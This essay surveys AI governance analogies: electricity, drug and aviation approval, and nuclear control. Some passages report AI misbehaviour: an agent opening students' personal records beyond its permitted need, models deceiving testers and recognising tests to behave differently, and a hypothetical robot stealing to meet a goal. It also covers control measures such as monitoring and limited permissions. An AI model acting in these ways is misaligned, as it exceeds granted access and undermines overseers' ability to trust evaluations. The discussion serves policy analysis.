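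Even a reliable tool speeds up only the part of a job it is used for. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can be held accountable for. He puts coding at perhaps a third of the work. If AI cut coding time to nothing and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would finish a project in two-thirds of the time, or 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require the other two parts to shrink too, and Narayanan thinks they are growing.

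People disagree about how fast AI has been adopted so far. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive and a chatbot is often free, so hours of use are a better measure. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, put generative AI's share of working hours at 0.5–3.5%. His figures imply that AI makes those hours 25% more productive, which would raise overall labour productivity by about 0.1–0.9%. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The AI figures all date from the first years of chatbots, before AI agents were common, so they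 are poor evidence of how fast companies are adopting agents now.

The historian Lee Vinsel supports the claim about adoption without relying on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), remarks he published in November in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, he describes a pattern that sociologists have found with many technologies. Hype encourages people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to learn, then keep it only if it works for them. Vinsel thinks people are adopting generative AI this way, and he has no doubt that it is useful for historical research. He adds that when an employer imposes a tool, the real adopter is the manager. This exception could be large, because a manager can introduce AI to thousands of workers without first persuading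 each of them.

### Electric motors in the factory

The essay's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who asked in 1990 why computers had done so little for productivity. He compared them with the electric motor.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where a belt could reach them, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth. The engine had to turn the whole shaft even when only a few machines were in use.

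Many of the first factory owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor. They kept the same shaft, belts and layout, and most of their costs stayed the same. Owners who saw how little their neighbours had gained had good reason to keep a steam engine that still worked.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Wires could go almost anywhere, so managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, and a worker could stop one machine without affecting the rest. But buildings designed around a shaft were badly suited to this. Owners needed new buildings and new ways of supervising production, and each industry had to experiment to find out which worked best. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and nearly 40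 years passed before the benefits showed clearly in productivity statistics.

In this comparison, a company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures resembles the factory owner who replaced one steam engine with one electric motor. The analogy is good, but factories were slow to electrify partly because their buildings and engines were too valuable to scrap. Software is cheaper to replace, so this may delay AI less.

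Safety rules for electricity developed during the same decades and mostly applied where people used it. Bad wiring started fires, and insurers paid for the damage. In 1894 insurers began to finance a laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products. Three years later insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on the first National Electrical Code, which many cities and states later made law. The code made buildings safer without limiting the size of generators. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI rather than on its development. This approach suited electricity because a fire usually damaged a limited area and investigators could often find the cause.

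### Keeping control without drastic measures

People could always switch off an electric motor, so the comparison with electricity holds only if they can also keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can do this without a scientific breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another such tool, and each advance in AI also increases what people can do with its help. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show,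 Klein introduces Narayanan's position as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the many methods of control that lie between the two extremes on which debates often concentrate. One extreme is to train a model so well that people can leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation and soon leads people to approve things without looking. Engineers already use most of the methods in between elsewhere. A company can give an AI agent access only to the files and accounts its task requires, make its actions reversible, halt it automatically at a set limit, and monitor it so that a person steps in only when necessary. The experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's data had moved in this direction by approving fewer actions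 in advance and interrupting more often.

Companies also need a reason to use these methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will often provide one, citing self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of its safety record. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the market did not work this way for social media, where it is very hard to show that a product caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. It was similarly hard to show that X-rays had caused cancers that took 30 years to appear, and neither the market nor the courts dealt with this well.

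The essay also addresses the fear that an AI system will pursue a goal nobody intended. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone gave it more important work. Organisations trust systems with more important work gradually, so one that takes orders too literally should fail early, while the stakes are low.

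This argument assumes that a system will behave in important tasks as it did in earlier, minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor know that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". That seems too confident, because if a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The essay also excludes military AI, where the pressure to hand over control may be strongest.

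### Resilience instead of restriction

This view leads to a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compare it with risk analysis, precaution and liability. The first two try to prevent harm in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows how people will use a technology. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and a court may be unable to establish the cause. Under resilience, governments act beforehand but do not need to predict exactly what will happen.

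Many of their proposals would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early-warning systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour more competition among AI companies and the release of open-weight models, though they concede that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

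Proponents of this view oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions on models may also fail to prevent harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email does not have the information to distinguish advertising from fraud, whereas email filters and secure browsers can protect people in either case.

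The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, defends this policy with the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders, who can test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

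They wrote this essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their argument about jobs but thinks AI's risks justify stronger measures. They concede that although slow diffusion limits how soon AI transforms the economy, an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adapt. The slow electrification of factories is therefore not evidence that AI's dangers will also arrive slowly. The case for resilience depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between computer security and biological weapons.

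Resilience is also hard to achieve in practice, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are poorly defended, and protecting them takes money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government is bad at this kind of work and has done little of it. They hope it will improve, and warn that otherwise it may have to resort to the drastic measures they oppose. Their criticism of restrictions may be right, but these institutions will remain vulnerable unless someone pays to defend them.

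### The forecast that radiologists would disappear

The best-known test of this view comes from medical imaging. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years. The forecast seemed reasonable, because radiologists spend much of their time looking for patterns in images and neural networks had recently become very good at that.

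In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that employment of radiologists had instead grown, even though they were adopting AI enthusiastically. His slides cite a projection that the profession will keep growing for decades.

One reason is that a faster and cheaper service attracts more demand. Suppose AI reduces the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20%, and doctors order 30% more scans. The total work is then 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04 times what it was, so a hospital needs slightly more radiologists. Narayanan adds in his slides that the growth does not seem to come from any skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than its list of tasks. Someone also has to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and the law generally requires that person to be a licensed doctor.

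Radiology is good evidence that a profession does not necessarily disappear soon after a machine can do its central task. But it is only one profession, and its strong legal protection and rising demand may make it atypical. Translation is a less certain case. Narayanan said in his keynote that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to human quality almost a decade ago. However, the 2025 essay had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

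### Whether AI could do the adapting

The main objection to comparing AI with electricity and computers is that AI may be able to do much of the work of adapting workplaces to it. Redesigning factories around electric motors took a long time, in large part because people had to do it. An AI agent can already write software to connect two systems, draft new procedures and prepare training material for staff. If agents became good enough at such work, the slowest stage of diffusion could speed up as the technology improves.

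The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon far exceeds human abilities, disputes that diffusion is as slow as *AI as Normal Technology* claims. He was also surprised that the paper gave so little attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Alexander doubts that people are close to the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting, because evolution never selected them for it.

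In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. Regulations restrict what firms may do, and much of what an organisation knows exists only in the habits of its staff. They also reject the idea that biology limits how well humans can forecast. In their view, human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, so advances in AI will often make human forecasters better too. In his keynote, Narayanan gave the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly, but a new treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients.

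This reply is convincing where the delay is physical, as when doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover. It is weaker for office work, where adapting is mostly writing, planning and programming. A new company could also organise itself around AI from the start, with no old procedures to replace, and take customers from slower competitors.

Narayanan's answer to such possibilities is partly political. He argues that letting AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems did exactly what their makers intended, and he wants laws to prevent it. But the slow pace then depends partly on political effort, and a comparison with electricity cannot show that this effort will succeed.

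In the keynote, Narayanan also says that he considers the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doubts that self-improvement alone would cause one, because a company could automate its AI research without producing a system that thinks like a person or transforms the economy. He says that today's models could already transform the economy, but only after a couple of decades of work outside the laboratory. A note in the 2025 guide says more directly that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs.

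In November Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study these questions, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), criticises two groups. The first, which includes both chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to protect them from change. The lab takes both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously, and it plans regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

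The founders also want to remove some of the obstacles. They ask, for example, whether computer simulation and reformed regulators could speed up drug testing. Patients might benefit greatly, but the original essay's argument depends on such obstacles giving society time to adjust. If reformers remove them, AI's effects will arrive sooner than the history of electricity suggests.

### The objection to the word "normal"

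Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, makes a different criticism of the essay in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that warnings of superintelligence exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks that calling AI normal makes its future seem settled, by placing it in a familiar story in which technology advances in one direction, called progress, and everyone has to adjust. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in the United States after the Second World War. She thinks people can still refuse AI, and that the important question is who has the power to decide.

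Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines society's future, and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. But their own statements give Watters some support. The founders of STABL describe bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as obstacles to progress, although people may have good reasons for both, such as protecting jobs. Electricity is also an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to refuse AI, because very few workplaces in industrial countries did without it.

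## The view that AI should be approved and investigated like drugs and aircraft

Most electrical goods and computers went on sale without government permission, but a new medicine or airliner needs it first. People who think AI is too dangerous to treat like electricity often want governments to copy the rules for medicines, aircraft or both. Drug regulation is the usual model for judging a product before it goes on sale. Aviation requires approvals too, but people admire it mainly as a model for learning from failures, including those that hurt nobody.

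### Two drug disasters and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, and its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. Diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze, causes kidney failure. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

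Selling an untested drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had made, and those six gallons caused all the deaths.

A bill to replace the outdated drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. After the deaths, Congress passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days. *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, describes how the FDA changed from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs to one that evaluated new ones.

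Under this rule, much depended on the individual reviewer. In 1960 the FDA gave its newest reviewer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. It was only her second application, and her supervisors expected no trouble with a sleeping pill, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey refused because the company's evidence of safety was more anecdotes than clinical studies. By 1962 it was clear that thousands of women in other countries who took thalidomide during pregnancy had given birth to children with shortened or missing limbs. The United States had 17 such births. The drug had never gone on sale there, but the manufacturer had given it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge.

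Congress unanimously passed a stricter law in October 1962, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the changes. A company now had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies whose subjects had given informed consent. It also had to report serious side effects after the drug went on sale. The FDA now had to approve a new drug before it could reach the market, whereas previously the agency's silence had counted as permission.

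Both drug laws needed a disaster to get through Congress, although reformers had worked for years before each one. People who want an equivalent for AI are asking legislators to act before a disaster.

### What a drug trial establishes

Before testing a drug on people, a company gives the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trial, and the agency has 30 days to review them. Trials then run in the phases that FDA's *Step 3* describes:

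| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | What researchers learn | Share of drugs that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and the immediate side effects | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First signs of benefit, and more about side effects | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific group, and its less common side effects | 25–30% |
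| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | How safe the drug is in ordinary use | |

Phase 3 provides most of the evidence for approval. Researchers usually compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not, to separate its effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway. A company normally needs two large trials of this kind. Only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through phase 3 (multiplying the shares in the table, 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30).

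Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is only about a 26% chance that any of them will suffer liver failure. Approval therefore protects well against common harms, but regulators rely on later reports from doctors and companies to find rare ones.

### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

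In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, certifies that the manufacturer can build aircraft to that design, and requires a certificate for each finished aircraft. Federal regulations define an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. If a fault appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive to correct it in aircraft that already have certificates, according to the National Academies.

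Aircraft cross borders, so countries investigate accidents under common rules. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from the United Nations civil aviation agency ICAO, summarises these rules. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

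The only purpose of an aircraft accident investigation is to prevent more accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any legal proceedings about blame to be separate from the investigation. This makes people more willing to talk, since a mechanic who expects a lawsuit has good reason to say little. US law also bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in lawsuits for damages, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a judge enforcing the ban.

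The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator without a conflict of interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains. Its recommendations are not binding, but regulators and transport companies follow most of them. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the mid-2000s, the board's chairman said they had adopted more than 82% of some 12,000.

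Airline accidents can kill many people, and they are so rare that investigators would miss a great deal if they studied nothing else. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots reported this near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, to their company. However, as Hooey explains in *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), no mechanism existed for sharing the warning with other airlines.

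NASA has run such a mechanism since April 1976, with money from the FAA. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a written account. The person's name and telephone number go on a detachable strip.
2. Two experienced analysts read the account within five working days. They may phone the person with questions, and if they find a hazard they alert whoever has the power to fix it.
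3. The analysts remove everything that could identify the person, send back the strip as proof that the report arrived, and destroy the original.
4. Accounts that receive a full analysis go into a public database.

The strip is useful to a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had no violations in the previous five years and reported the breach to NASA within 10 days. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Many alerts concern minor hazards. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for an active taxiway.

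Pilots are on board, so they also have a personal motive to report safety problems, which no rule could give them. Early X-ray operators, who were also at risk, adopted safer habits for themselves long before they protected patients as carefully. Most people who build or operate AI systems would not be hurt by a failure, so their reporting depends more on outside incentives.

### Proposals to copy these systems for AI

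In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose forecast about radiologists had failed, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Hinton wants AI companies to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He argued on a podcast that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to persuade the FDA, and that AI should face at least the same demand, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026).

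The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the campaign group published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Covering use as well as deployment is important because products can cause harm before they are released. Thalidomide harmed Americans although it never went on sale in the United States, and an AI company can use a model internally before releasing it.

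The institute points out that no US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. In August 2026 the White House went ahead with cybersecurity tests for advanced models, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the tests are voluntary and their standards secret. A month earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Such a body could have real powers, but the industry would influence it more than drug companies influence the FDA.

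States have gone further. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach, arguing that the companies hold much of the expertise and that governments need more evidence before they write stricter rules. SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and assigns a state agency to monitor incidents.

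### An incident without a record

Anna August, who audits AI systems, thinks reporting has to start with much smaller events. In 2026 a university hired her to examine an AI agent that answered students' questions about the academic calendar and other organisational matters. She found that the agent had started opening students' personal records, which it did not need for its answers, though it did nothing further with them. The university's engineers learned what had happened from the access logs and fixed the fault. They made no official record, because no rule required one and nobody was responsible for tracking such events. Another university using the same agent would have learned nothing from the incident, just as TWA learned nothing from United's near miss.

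August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, proposes three legal requirements:

- Developers would register frontier models before deployment.
- Companies would have to report incidents by a fixed legal deadline.
- Independent auditors would examine testing environments as well as released products.

August's requirements cover testing environments because the most serious agent incidents of 2026 began there, and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider heard of them. The requirements would not slow developers down, which she considers an advantage because she doubts that any company or country is in a position to stop first. But this also makes her scheme much weaker than Hinton's, because officials would only register models and could not reject them.

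The European Union's AI Act would not have required the university to report anything. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that deploy them, to report serious incidents. August explains that a chatbot for general questions is not in the high-risk category, that the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and that a near miss without harm would not count as a serious incident. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

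Aviation's experience supports August on near misses but raises a question about her legal deadline. NASA's system is voluntary, and pilots who report within 10 days gain protection. A company that has to report a near miss to an agency that can fine it may decide that the event was not an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want to make reporting less burdensome. They add that no standards yet exist for what an AI incident report should contain.

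Purely voluntary reporting also has a poor record. After the 2026 incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reports and powers to investigate. Aviation combines compulsory investigation with voluntary reporting. The NASA system protects people who report problems other than accidents and crimes, which the authorities investigate whether or not anyone volunteers information. An AI law could similarly require serious incidents to be reported to a regulator, and let people report near misses confidentially to a separate body that cannot punish anyone.

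### AI systems that regulators already approve

Pre-market approval of AI is already routine in medicine. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a doctor interpreting the image. The software examines photographs of a patient's eyes and recommends either seeing a specialist or repeating the test in a year. In a trial of 900 patients with diabetes, it correctly identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not.

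Other devices assist a doctor. In 2021 the FDA approved GI Genius, which highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, after a trial with 700 people. Doctors found confirmed adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients when using it, compared with 42.0% without it. The former FDA official Henry Miller cites this example in *AI Plays Vital Role in Medical Imaging, and is Already Effectively Regulated* (2025) and says the agency had authorised more than 500 AI imaging devices by July 2025. He concludes that new rules for medical AI would be superfluous and that Congress should concentrate on unregulated products such as ChatGPT.

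Miller calls FDA review "rigorous", which is truer of GI Genius than of many of the other devices. The FDA has moved some image-reading software from its strictest device class to the middle one, where similarity to an earlier product is often enough for authorisation. The number of authorised devices therefore does not show how many went through a clinical trial.

Software also raises a problem that drugs do not, because its makers want to keep improving it and a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review. The FDA now lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter on US rules for radiology,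 interprets this as a sign that the agency is open to software that changes with experience, but adds that software that keeps adjusting itself while in use still does not fit device rules well.

A regulator could also have doctors supervise an AI system as they would a junior colleague, and loosen the supervision in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a visit to a doctor. A doctor could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

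If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be around 3%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. By the same reasoning, after 500 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are minor and reversible, but it would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

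### What a general-purpose model lacks

All these approvals depend on a fixed product, a stated use and a measurable outcome. The test for diabetic eye disease has all three. A general-purpose language model, which people may use for anything from homework to running a company's computers, meets these conditions much less well.

Every tablet of an approved medicine contains the same compound, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and what an agent does also depends on the harness and tools around the model, which a customer may choose. Regulators could partly address this by approving one version at a time and requiring a new review for large changes. But this would not work for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain one after its approval. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law also covers the wrong models. It relies partly on a compute threshold, an amount of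 training computation above which legal duties apply. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it.

A language model's intended use is harder to state. A phase 3 trial tests whether a drug helps a specific group of patients, but no trial could cover everyone who uses a language model and every purpose they use it for. Evidence that a model is a good tutor is weak evidence that it can safely manage a bank account. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the FDA never considered, but they are licensed professionals, whereas anyone can give a language model a new task.

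Regulators can measure some properties of a general model, such as how often it finds security flaws or exceeds its permissions, but it is much less clear how these scores relate to harm in the world. A drug trial mostly measures what happens to the people who take the drug, whereas the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model might never have used that model. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Matias and Zhang think that some training methods reward models for misleading testers, and that scientists have no reliable way to correct for this.

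### Approving uses or developers instead

One reply is that regulators should approve particular uses and leave the general model alone. Medicine already works this way, and Miller recommends this approach. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who puts a low probability on an AI catastrophe, also prefers to apply existing laws to AI within each industry. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria for calling a model safe enough. A hospital regulator can reasonably answer that question, because doctors largely agree on what a correct diagnosis is.

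Approving uses would prevent many ordinary failures, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a computer will not ask a regulator for approval. A system also may not stay within its approved use. August's university chatbot had a narrow and harmless purpose, but it opened private records. The university could have prevented this by denying the agent access to the records, so a regulator of uses would have to inspect an agent's permissions as well as its purpose.

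The other reply is to approve the developer's safety process. Aviation is again a precedent, since the FAA certifies manufacturers as well as aircraft. An AI regulator could require a developer to show how it tests its models, secures their weights, monitors agents and decides whether to release a product. California's law partly follows this approach, but the state does not have to approve a company's plans before the company acts on them. Approving the process does not depend on a product being fixed or having a single use, so it suits general-purpose models better than a copy of the drug system would.

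The weakness of this approach is that the regulator depends heavily on the company's own knowledge and honesty. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both accidents partly to flight-control software whose dangers the assessment had underestimated. Regulators had been certifying aircraft for decades by then. An AI regulator would start with less experience and fewer agreed tests, so it would need its own technical staff and independent auditors who could examine a model before the developer deployed it.

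## The view that AI should be controlled like nuclear technology

A national regulator can inspect AI developers in its own country but not their foreign rivals. People who fear a race between states, or models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, therefore often look to nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments have tried to control it across borders since 1945. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

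### Secrecy and the race for uranium

The physicist Leo Szilárd tried to control nuclear technology before anyone knew how to build it. In 1933 he realized that a nuclear chain reaction would grow by itself if each reaction triggered more than one other, and he saw that it could have military uses. He told few people and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

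Keeping chain reactions secret was easy while hardly anyone else had thought of them. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and published almost immediately. Szilárd planned to ask two leading physicists, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, to keep quiet about chain reactions, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each come up with the idea independently. Szilárd persuaded Fermi to stay silent. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and its second article, in April 1939, showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a weapons project.

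Szilárd later succeeded in stopping two American articles on reactors and plutonium. But in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists' names were disappearing from the journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. Soviet spies then obtained perhaps 10,000 pages from the American and British programmes, which probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Ord thinks rivals would learn an AI developer's main ideas within about two months to two years, even if its security matched that of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He concludes that developers cannot leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their lead may not give them time to finish the research.

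The Allies also tried to buy up uranium ore. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade supply, which hindered the Soviet Union. The monopoly could not last, because low-grade ore is abundant.

### The Baruch Plan

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb believed that only an international body could prevent an arms race. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked Oppenheimer and other consultants to design such a body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their plan as the most detailed American proposal of the time.

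The consultants assumed that inspections alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. They proposed that a UN agency own all uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the agency, which would spread its plants around the world so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

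Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, made it much tougher before presenting it. He told delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He wanted swift punishment that no country could veto for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He left most mining and refining to private companies. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could back out with little to lose.

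Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal, that every country destroy its atomic bombs within three months and punish violators under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Neither paused its weapons programme during the talks. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

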